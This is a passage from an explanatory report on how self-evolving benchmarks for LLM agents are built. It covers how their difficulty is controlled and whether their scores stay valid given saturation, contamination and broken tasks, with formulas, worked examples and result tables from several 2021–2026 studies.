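# Self-evolving benchmarks for LLM agents: how they are built, how their difficulty is controlled, and whether their scores stay valid

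## Why fixed agent tests wear out and what a self-evolving benchmark is

A self-evolving benchmark is an AI test that produces new, often harder, versions of its own tasks as the models it measures improve. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets developers and regulators compare models. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that researchers write the tasks once and every later model faces the same set. Static benchmarks now become outdated quickly. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new tests for language models that appear and fall "with clockwork regularity". Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index on evaluations that should stay hard for years but "are saturated in months".

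The benchmarks in this report test agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line and responding to the results.

### How an agent benchmark works

Terminal-Bench is a widely used set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task. An instruction in ordinary language states the goal. A container, meaning an isolated software environment that starts the same for every attempt, holds the files and programs the agent may use. Tests check the result, and a reference solution shows one valid way to reach the goal.

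Harbor, a program that runs tasks of this kind, includes a very small example in its *Tutorial*. The instruction tells the agent to create an SSH key pair, two matching files that let a user log in to a remote computer, with given file names and no password. The agent works in a container that holds a bare Linux system and the SSH software, issuing commands and reading the output until it stops on its own or two minutes run out. A verifier, which can be code, a model or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. In this task, the verifier is a short script that tests whether both files exist, whether their access permissions are right, and whether the public key begins with "ssh-rsa". The script records a 1 if all three tests pass and a 0 otherwise. Before any model tries the task, its author runs the reference solution, a single command, through the same tests. If the reference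 solution scores 0, the task itself is broken.

Even this toy example can score an agent wrongly. None of the three tests checks for a password, so an agent that ignored that part of the instruction would still earn a 1. An agent that saved a valid key of a newer type under the required name would earn a 0, although the instruction never says which type to use. Running the reference solution reveals neither fault, because it shows only that at least one solution passes.

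A benchmark repeats this procedure over many tasks and reports the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. Pass@1 is the success rate of single attempts. Pass@3 is the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass^3 is the share on which all three do. The choice of metric makes a large difference. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran the model GPT-5.6-Terra three times on each of 48 tasks and reported a Pass@3 of 81.25% and a Pass^3 of 52.08%.

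An agent's score always depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group upgraded its tools, environments and limits on text length for one coding benchmark in February 2026, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly.

### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, shows how quickly a test can approach saturation. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes it as intended to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", and in early 2025 the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, 22 months later. That model could use tools, so some of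 the gain may come from them.

A high score is not yet saturation in the strict sense. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require two things: the top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must approach the benchmark's ceiling, which they infer from the scores that models have reached. If only the first holds they speak of stagnation, which a better generation of models may break. They turn this into an index. Let s₁ be the best score on a benchmark, s₅ the fifth best, and n the number of tasks. Then

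SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α], R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, S = exp(−R²)

SE is the expected noise in the gap between the two models' scores, R measures the gap relative to that noise, and S approaches 1 as the gap becomes small compared with the noise. The exponent α, set at 0.5, limits how much a larger test can reduce SE. If a benchmark has 400 tasks, the best model scores 80% and the fifth 75%, then SE is about 0.13 and S about 0.87, which counts as high saturation.

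By this measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied showed high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on α. With α = 1, which gives the ordinary formula for sampling error, the leaderboard just described gets an S of about 0.06, which counts as low. They found that changing α from 0.5 to 1 leaves only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same saturation band but barely changes their ranking. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore better established than the claim that nearly half are highly saturated. The index also has no separate term for the score ceiling, so stagnation raises it as readily as saturation does.

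Older benchmarks and smaller ones tended to score higher on the index. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a firm conclusion. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news, because a ceiling score on a valid test means that models have mastered the task.

Contamination means that test tasks, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public software projects. Each task gives the agent a bug report and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check the agent's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns and found remembered details in all three. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact original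 fix for one task after a short hint, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the task description and the fix for another from little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description does not ask for, and the model's written reasoning used information from the project's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

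SWE-Bench Pro, the successor OpenAI recommended, did not last either. Leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. At that rate, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Some of the broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass.

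### The loop and its three aims

Replacing a worn-out benchmark by hand takes experts months, about as long as the replacement stays useful. Self-evolving benchmarks automate most of that work in a loop. The loop starts from existing tasks, called seed tasks. A generator, usually a language model, proposes new tasks based on them, called evolved tasks. Validation removes the broken ones. A trial on one or more models then measures how hard the rest are, and an acceptance rule determines which to keep. The developers release the accepted tasks as a new version, and the results guide the next round of proposals.

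EvoProbe covers the whole loop. Guo and colleagues took seeds from an existing computer-security benchmark and had eight language models write new tasks, each with a container, a scoring script and a reference solution. A program launched every container and ran the scoring script on the reference solution. One designated model then attempted each task, and tasks on which it got a full score were removed. This model was the only member of the target panel, the set of models whose failures determine whether a task is hard enough. Agents and human reviewers looked for shortcuts and inconsistencies, and the humans made the final decision. Over two rounds, 66 of 169 candidate tasks were kept. For the second round, the task-writing models also received a summary of where earlier attempts had stalled and which strategies had worked.

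All eight models scored lower on the second round. Pass^3 fell from 10.42% to 6.25%, a relative drop of 40%. With eight models and 18 tasks per round, this means that the number of model-task combinations with three successes fell from only 15 to 9 out of 144. The decline in every model's score is stronger evidence than the size of the drop, but 18 tasks is still a small sample.

Systems that share this loop may use it for quite different purposes. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task's concept from its recipe. The concept defines what the task tests by specifying a scientific domain, a type of data and the operations the solver must perform. The recipe sets out how to test this: which files to supply, what to state in the question and what to leave for the solver to work out. For example, one concept is predicting a crystal structure from the sizes of its ions.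 Its recipe picks a compound, puts the ion sizes in one file and the classification rules in another, and keeps the formulas out of the question.

The smallest change is to replace questions with new ones of equal difficulty that test the same concept with different details. This helps with contamination. If a model does worse on the new questions than on the old ones, it had probably memorised some of the old ones. Other systems deal with saturation by making questions harder. Kim and colleagues do this when they revise a recipe so that a shortcut no longer works, and BenchEvolver and TRACE, the system in *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025), are also designed to raise difficulty. Lower scores are the intended result here, so they don't by themselves reveal anything new about the models. A benchmark may also change what it tests, as AutoSciBench does when it replaces the concept and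 EvoProbe does when it steers new tasks toward the stages where agents got stuck. Old and new scores then measure partly different abilities.

These aims mix in practice, and headline figures seldom separate them. Average solver accuracy was 22.4 percentage points lower on AutoSciBench's computational biology tasks, and 25.5 points lower on its materials science tasks, than on the human-made benchmarks that seeded them. But the system sends each task back for revision until it is both checkable and hard for the solvers, so much of the gap results from the revision process itself.

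A self-evolving benchmark changes its tasks, whereas a benchmark *for* self-evolving agents measures how the agent changes. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is of the second kind. It tests whether agents that keep a memory from one task to the next become better or more efficient with experience. It arranges 32 fixed tasks in sequences and tracks success and the amount of text the agent processes. On repeated tasks, one agent system cut that amount by roughly 68% while another hardly improved, at comparable success rates.

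### From people to generators

The idea predates LLM agents. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform where people wrote examples to fool a language model, and other people confirmed that the model, not the writer, had made the mistake. Developers could then train stronger models on these examples and start another round against the new models. One of the four initial tasks was to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Models that scored above 90% on older static datasets for this task could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds.

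The paper describes several weaknesses, most of which also apply to automatic systems. People who write to fool a model may produce unnatural text. They may also focus on the quirks of one target model, so Kiela and colleagues suggest using several different models at once. Scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, which they thought was probably the main hurdle to adoption. The examples are also expensive. One for the adversarial sentence task cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for one in an older static set. Each useful example cost more as models improved, because crowd workers in later rounds fooled the model less than one time in ten.

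From 2023 on, researchers began using programs and language models to write test questions. A 2024 system called Benchmark Self-Evolving applied a fixed list of edits to existing questions, and *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* treats it as a forerunner. Agent tasks are harder to generate than questions because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the generator must also build the data and the environment that the solver has to explore, and either can contain errors.

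### Missing ability or faulty test

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. When scores fall on a new version of a benchmark, the agents may lack that ability, or the test may be flawed. False difficulty is a low pass rate caused by a faulty, ambiguous or unsolvable task.

Three experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before release, yet many were still faulty. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function by a name that the instruction never mentions, so many correct solutions crash. In another, the instruction describes one bug but the tests cover three. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated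 an error rate of 5–10%. A model that solved every sound task and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9% after half a year of slow gains, so the apparent limit of the models was in good part due to faulty tasks.

A self-evolving benchmark is more vulnerable to broken tasks than a static one because it selects tasks that models fail. For example, a generator might propose 1,000 tasks, including 100 broken ones that no model can pass. If the target panel also fails 180 of the 900 sound tasks, a filter that keeps only failures leaves 280 tasks, and the broken share rises from 10% to 36%. If the models improve and fail only 90 of the sound tasks, the broken share after filtering rises to 53%, even though the generator hasn't changed. Unless validation removes the broken tasks first, the benchmark gets worse as models improve, and the pass rate alone can't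 be used to detect this.

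## Regenerating questions from templates, adjustable environments and fresh material

A filter that keeps only failed tasks collects more broken ones as models improve, so it matters how a generator gets its answers. If a language model writes a question and then solves it, an error in its solution looks like a failure by the tested model. Some generators avoid this by using ordinary code to create a solution first and then build a question around it, so the answer is correct by construction. Developers can also change the details or size of such a task.

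### Random graphs as questions

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early generator of this kind for reasoning questions. It starts from a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. For arithmetic questions, the graph is a tree. Each leaf, or bottom node, gets a random number from 1 to 10, and each higher node gets a random operation to apply to the nodes directly below it. The result at the top node is the answer. The tree's depth is its number of levels, and its width is the number of nodes directly below each higher node.

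A tree of depth 3 and width 2 has four leaves. Suppose the program draws A = 5, B = 3, C = 7 and D = 2. Working up the tree, it computes E = A + B = 8, F = C − D = 5 and G = E × F = 40. It then uses a fixed sentence pattern to write each node as text, such as "The value of A is 5", and ends by asking for the value of G. The program can create a new question by changing the numbers and operations, or a longer one by adding a level. It can also shuffle the sentences or add irrelevant ones.

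The same scheme produces linear equations, three types of logic puzzle and two types of problem about routes through a graph. Zhu and colleagues considered having GPT-4 turn the plain sentences into stories, but put this off because they could not easily check that the resulting problems still made sense.

They also worked out how often the program would repeat itself. With k operations, n leaf values, depth d and width w, the number of possible trees is

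N = k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1))

The first exponent counts the operation nodes and the second counts the leaves. With six operations, ten values, depth 4 and width 2, a tree has seven operation nodes and eight leaves, so there are 6⁷ × 10⁸, or about 28 trillion, possible trees. The chance of a repeat given in the paper, about 10⁻¹⁵, is lower than its formula implies. At the easiest setting, depth 2 and width 2, the formula gives only 600 trees, while each test set has 500 questions. A model trained on enough questions at that level could have seen nearly all of them, so the protection against repeats depends on the difficulty.

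Zhu and colleagues tested each task type at four levels of complexity, and most scores dropped sharply from the easiest level to the hardest. GPT-3.5-Turbo's arithmetic score, for example, fell by 23%. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored similarly on easy questions but clearly differed on hard ones. In separate tests of each setting on GPT-3.5-Turbo, greater depth lowered scores the most.

Zhu and colleagues also found that three small models, phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B, scored zero on every task type despite excellent results on older benchmarks. They suggest that contamination or poor training data may explain the contrast. But two of the task types have only two possible answers, so guessing should succeed about half the time. Zeros on those tasks more likely mean that the models failed to put their answers between the required symbols.

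The settings also control a kind of difficulty that matters little for agents, because an agent that can run code can compute G with a few lines of Python, however deep the tree is. Generators for agents therefore need to produce tasks in which the agent has to gather the information itself.

### Agent tasks with adjustable settings

Existing agent benchmarks seldom control how long or how hard their tasks are. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that simulates customer service, where telecom tasks took 59.6 steps on average and airline tasks took 24.9. Three models scored about 74–79% on retail tasks but only 34–49% on telecom tasks, so an average score depends heavily on how many tasks come from each domain.

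Their own generator has one setting for length and another for difficulty. Each task is a grid of five rows and seven columns. In course scheduling, one of six domains, every cell holds a course with attributes such as credits, price and difficulty. The generator first fills the grid at random, then derives global rules that the grid satisfies, such as a minimum of 85 credits and a maximum total price of 10,895. Finally, it empties some cells, called hidden slots, which the agent must refill.

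Each hidden slot has its own local rule and 25 candidate courses. One candidate is the original course. Some of the others break the local rule, so the agent can eliminate them without looking at the rest of the grid. The rest are decoys, which satisfy the local rule but make it impossible to satisfy the global rules. In one example, the local rule allows a course difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460. Of the 24 wrong candidates, 17 break this rule and 7 are decoys. The number of hidden slots, H, sets the length of the task. The decoy budget, B, is the total number of decoys and sets the difficulty of the task.

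The agent can ask which candidates meet a condition, such as a price below some limit. It can also ask whether the grid breaks a rule, but the reply is only yes or no. It can't download all the attributes and let a program search for the solution.

To see how the generator picks decoys, suppose two slots are empty, 10 units of money are left, and the original courses cost 4 and 6. A course that costs 5 is a valid decoy for the first slot because 5 + 6 exceeds 10. For the second slot, the generator must check each candidate against both options for the first. A course that costs 7 passes because 4 + 7 and 5 + 7 both exceed 10.

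This check guarantees that each task has exactly one solution. Any wrong grid that satisfies all the local rules has a last slot, in the order of generation, that contains a decoy. Every later slot contains its original course. The generator accepted that decoy only because it breaks a global rule when all later slots contain their original courses, whatever the earlier slots contain, so the wrong grid breaks a global rule too. Unlike the script in the SSH key example, a scoring script that compares the agent's grid with the original will therefore never reject a valid alternative.

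The guarantee covers correctness but not difficulty. The generator prefers decoys that break a rule only once the later slots are full, because an agent notices those late. It relaxes this preference after 30, 50 and 70 attempts without finding one. Two tasks with the same budget may therefore differ in how hard their decoys are to spot.

Yang and colleagues introduce B as running from 0 to 10, but in their experiments it went up to 25, with H between 1 and 21. They tested the settings on three sizes of Qwen3.5. Without decoys, the number of steps rose roughly in proportion to H. With 15 hidden slots, scores fell as B rose. The benchmark has 324 tasks, just one for each combination of H, B and domain. The score for each pair of H and B values therefore rests on six tasks, and a single success moves it by almost 17 points. That is enough to show a trend, but not to measure how much harder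 two extra decoys make a task. The effects of the two settings also overlap, since the scores of stronger models fell when H rose as well.

Across all settings, 13 models scored between 0.6% and 84.9%, and among Qwen3.5 models of the same design, larger ones always beat smaller ones. None of the 13 came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so these results do not show whether the hardest settings would still challenge the leading agents.

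Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, apply one difficulty formula to very different tasks. Their 42 tasks ask agents to read, repair or write the weights of neural networks, the numbers that determine what a network does, without training the network. A difficulty level L sets some quantity v in the task:

v(L) = v₀ × g^L

Here v₀ is the starting value and g is the growth factor. In one task, the agent must find dead neurons, units that can never become active. It has to trace the network through 3 hidden layers at L = 1 and 9 at L = 2, so v₀ = 1 and g = 3. L = 3 would need 27 layers, but the benchmark currently allows at most 24, so the number of layers can't triple again.

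The generator also protects against memorisation by creating networks from new random seeds and then rearranging them. If two neurons swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same function, but a memorised position now points to the wrong neuron.

The reported runs don't show whether scores fall as L rises, because they all used the default level and the same seed. At that level, on a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535, Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.466 and Claude Haiku 5.5 0.402. Marasini and colleagues also checked solvability only at the default level. For 39 of the 42 tasks, their reference solution scored at least 0.5 and beat a simple baseline by at least 0.2. Half of the 42 reference solutions rely on access that the agents don't have, so they prove that a solution exists but not that an agent could find it. Larger tasks may also not be much harder, since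 an agent that writes a correct program for 3 layers might be able to run it on 24 with little extra effort.

This mismatch between setting and difficulty is common. A 2026 survey by Li, Jin and colleagues, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, found well-established ways to check that an environment is correct, but little research on how to evaluate its complexity. Developers therefore need to measure how a setting affects the performance of real models. A system called BeTaL uses such measurements to tune the settings automatically.

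### Keeping the task and changing the tools

A benchmark can also become harder while its questions stay the same. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the servers that the agent uses. These servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools such as a train timetable or a to-do list. Liu and colleagues traced the version histories of 515 real MCP servers and found that, by the latest release, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

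Old versions of these servers often no longer run, so the researchers simulated updates. They selected 123 servers with 1,272 tools. The model DeepSeek-Chat wrote tasks that require several tools, and 201 tasks passed automatic and human checks. The researchers defined 11 types of change to whole tools, their parameters or their descriptions. In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one type and edited the server's code, and was told to keep the original functions working. DeepSeek-Chat then wrote and ran tests on the modified tools. Each agent attempted the same tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced after three and five rounds of change.

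Building these tasks does not produce a correct answer to check against, so a model, DeepSeek-Chat, rated from 1 to 10 how fully the agent had completed each task. The researchers averaged five such ratings. To check the ratings, three experts ranked attempts by three of the agents at the three stages. Their rankings correlated with DeepSeek-Chat's at an average of 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the agent.

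| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −0.96 |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −0.77 |
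| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.03 |

Nine of the 12 models did worse after five rounds, and the three gains are too small to distinguish from noise. The changes also separated models that the original servers could not: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 started within 0.08 points of each other, but by the end Opus led by more than half a point. Opus's predecessor wrote the changes, which may have helped Opus, although Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, lost more points than any other model.

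Liu and colleagues also combine performance and stability in a single score. For each task, they take an agent's mean rating over the three stages and subtract the standard deviation. An agent with ratings of 8, 8 and 8 gets 8, while one with 9, 5 and 9 gets about 5.4. Opus 4.6 came first with 6.09, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 with 5.22.

Broken tasks do not seem to explain the lower ratings. In one task, a user wanted the morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. On the original server, the agent searched by city name and found all of them. The new description of the search tool mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just two stations, and missed the rest. Its rating fell from a perfect score to 5, although the description still allowed a search by name. The average effects of different types of change also suggest that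 the tasks were not broken. Adding a tool lowered ratings by 0.96 points on average, one of the largest effects, even though this leaves the existing tools alone. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13. These averages are rough because when several changes affected one task, the researchers divided the effect equally among them.

Liu and colleagues also ran 86 of the tasks on 50 real older server versions that still worked. Scores were lower there than on the current versions, by 12.3% for GPT-5.4, 11.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% for Opus 4.6. They take this as confirmation that real changes cause the same problems. But older servers generally have fewer tools, and the tasks were designed around the newer versions, so some older servers may have lacked a function that the task needed.

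*EvoHarnessBench* (2026), led by Salesforce Research, relies less on language models. It takes 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks that come with their own verifiers, and a fixed procedure sorts their tools, written skills and specialist helper agents into stages. Each stage adds more of these and removes nothing. Salesforce Research found that agents could fail tasks they had previously solved, with a worst-case loss of 34.7% when the number of helper agents grew. Missing functions can't explain that loss, because everything the agent had used before was still available.

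### Harvesting new material by date

Other benchmarks collect material that people have only just produced instead of generating it. LiveCodeBench (2024) is a well-known early example, which *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes as gathering recently released programming problems. A model can't have trained on problems written after its training ended. *Uncheatable Eval* applies the same idea to ordinary text and regularly measures how well models predict, and can therefore compress, new writing of many types.

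*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of software tasks for agents, similar to those in SWE-bench Verified. It started with about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to bug reports or feature requests in public Python projects. Simple filters, such as requiring the change to add or modify tests, left about 153,400. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Finally, a program ran the tests before and after the original fix and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every such test passed afterwards, and no previously passing test failed. This produced 21,336 tasks, of which 294 form the benchmark.

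The researchers run every model themselves, five times, with the same simple agent software. They mark results as possibly contaminated if they include tasks older than the model's release. This rule is cautious, because training data usually ends some time before release. A task from April 2025 is new to a model released that month but may be in the training data of any later one, so the researchers have to keep collecting new tasks.

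A task's date is a poor guide to its difficulty. Between tasks from January 2025 and tasks from March and April 2025, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8.2% to 11.2%. Badertdinov and colleagues tried to add difficulty labels with a model trained on human judgements. It predicted correctly in 81% of test cases whether a task would take a person more than an hour, but always answering "less than an hour" would have been correct in 76%.

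All seven open models tested on both sets scored lower on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version dropped from 39.7% to 21.3%. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could harder or faulty tasks, since people had screened SWE-bench Verified and nobody had screened the new tasks one by one. Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but scored 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. Both versions faced the same tasks each time, so a general difference in difficulty is a less likely explanation. The March version had probably improved in ways that helped mainly on the older benchmark.

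### Whether rewritten questions resist contamination

Harvesting depends on a steady supply of new material, so many developers rewrite existing questions instead. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested 20 ways to do this on five question-answering benchmarks in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025). They chose ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that showed no signs of contamination in three checks. They then deliberately contaminated the models, either mildly, by training them once on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples, or intensively, by training them three times on the benchmark alone.

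They judged each rewriting method by two numbers. Let H(x, y) be the share of questions on which two lists of right and wrong answers differ. Then

Fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on original questions, clean model on rewritten questions)

Resistance = 1 − H(clean model on rewritten questions, contaminated model on rewritten questions)

Suppose a clean model gets questions 1 and 2 of five right in the original version, and 1 and 3 in the rewritten version. Its accuracy is 40% both times, so comparing total scores would show no change, but the results differ on two questions, so fidelity is 0.6. If the model also gets question 2 of the rewritten version right after contamination, one result has changed and resistance is 0.8.

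Sixteen of the methods try to keep the meaning of each question, but none significantly improved resistance to contamination over the unchanged questions on every benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, resistance to mild contamination was 0.882 without rewriting and 0.888 after replacing words with synonyms. A combination of six edits raised it to 0.901, but fidelity fell to 0.686. Heavy editing can also break questions. One rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" added that the voter lives in the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

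The other four methods use a language model to write new questions based on the old ones. These did resist contamination. On MMLU, the two best scored about 0.97 for resistance but only about 0.66 for fidelity. For example, one question asked for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The new version asked how this reaction compares with other acid-base reactions, which is considerably harder. Sun and colleagues conclude that no method combines high fidelity with high resistance.

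That conclusion is too strict for a benchmark that is supposed to produce new questions. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly in each of two unrelated, equally difficult sets, its results on paired questions will match only 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so a perfect replacement set would have very low fidelity. For generators like DyVal, the better test is whether clean models have similar pass rates on the old and new sets. The low resistance of light rewriting matters more, because it shows that changing the wording is usually not enough. But translating RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 and kept fidelity at 0.962.

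### Memorised answers and learned templates

A contaminated model may have memorised the answers to particular questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed one answer option from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 supplied the exact missing wording 57% of the time. Changing the numbers or names in a question defeats this kind of memorisation. But a model can also learn a method that works for all questions of one type and for little else, and new questions of the same type don't reveal that.

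Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, separated the two effects. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained the small open model Olmo 3 on one half, and tested it on both. In some runs they trained on exact copies of the questions, and in others on semantic duplicates, which pose the same underlying problem in different words. They also tested the model on a related benchmark. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with a range where they tried several kinds of duplicate.

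| Benchmark | Training material | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
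| MBPP (short programs) | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

A model that memorises answers improves only on the questions it trained on, and training on exact copies of MBPP questions had almost exactly this effect. A model that learns a template also improves on the half of the benchmark it did not train on, but not on a related benchmark, as happened with MuSR. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions improved all three scores, so the model seems to have become better at programming in general.

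The MuSR result matters most for self-evolving benchmarks because the other half of the questions serves as a new version. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 87%, although the model had never seen those questions. One reservation is that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, so a modest real improvement might not have shown up there. Another is that the training material included worked solutions by the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which probably taught the model more than questions and answers alone would have. The ZebraLogic result is weaker evidence because about half of its questions were already in Olmo 3's training data.

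Smaller amounts of duplicated data also raised scores. Spiesberger and colleagues split a set of MuSR questions in half and mixed four semantic duplicates of each question in one half, 500 in total, into 9,500 ordinary training examples. For three models, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. The researchers chose this amount based on Olmo 3's real training data, which contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP task and of 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. Standard filters miss nearly all of these duplicates, and the best single method removed 6.5%.

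Some regeneration methods produce semantic duplicates on purpose. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes DyCodeEval, which changes the setting of a programming problem but keeps its logic. A model that has learned to solve the original has an advantage on every variation. A similar objection applies to random generation from a fixed template. Zhu and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on DyVal's output improved its scores on all seven task types.

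Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that change continuously because they are harder to duplicate, but their MuSR result suggests that new questions in the same style are not enough. They also advise developers to report scores on a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model performs well above chance. If a model improves on each new version of a self-evolving benchmark but not on the second benchmark, it has probably learned the generator's template.

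## Turning existing tasks into harder ones

A saturated benchmark needs harder tasks, and its generator must produce correct answers to tasks that strong models fail. Early generators edited a question and then worked out the new answer. Later ones build a harder solution first and then write a question to fit it.

### Six ways to edit a question

*Benchmark Self-Evolving* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) defined six edits that a language model can make to an existing question. Its main example is a school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset, in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day.

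| Edit | What changes | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative question | Janet also uses two eggs a day for an omelette. How much does she earn in a week? | $98 |
| More complex question | How many days does she need to save $100? | 6 |
| Paraphrase | The same facts appear in different words | $18 |
| Noise | Janet also has cows, but keeps the leftover milk | $18 |
| Changed facts | The ducks lay 20 eggs, she eats five, and the price is $2.50 | $27.50 |
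| Question about a sub-skill | Which reasoning steps does the problem require? | A list of two steps |

GPT-4 carried out every step. It discarded the roughly 9% of original questions that it could not answer, then wrote new versions of the rest, each with a right answer and a wrong one. It kept a new question only if it then accepted the right answer and rejected the wrong one. This check removed about 24% of the new questions. The process turned 400 questions from four datasets into about 1,600.

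Most models did worse on the new questions. On GSM8K, excluding the sub-skill questions, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 73.1% and GPT-4's from 100% to 93.1%. GPT-4 started at 100% because the filter had removed every question it got wrong. More complex questions lowered scores the most, while paraphrases and noise had little effect.

To see whether faulty questions explained the drop, the researchers examined 115 new questions that ChatGPT had answered wrongly and judged 110 of the questions to be correct. Faulty questions are more common among those a model gets wrong, so an error rate of about 4% in this sample is a good sign, although the researchers were checking their own system.

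Lower scores don't guarantee that a benchmark separates models better. Wang and colleagues also report that the edits widen the gaps between models, and GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT on GSM8K grew from 8 to 20 points. But the gap between the best and worst of the five models stayed at about 60 points, and on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, it shrank from 65 to 45.

### Why fixed edits fit agent tasks badly

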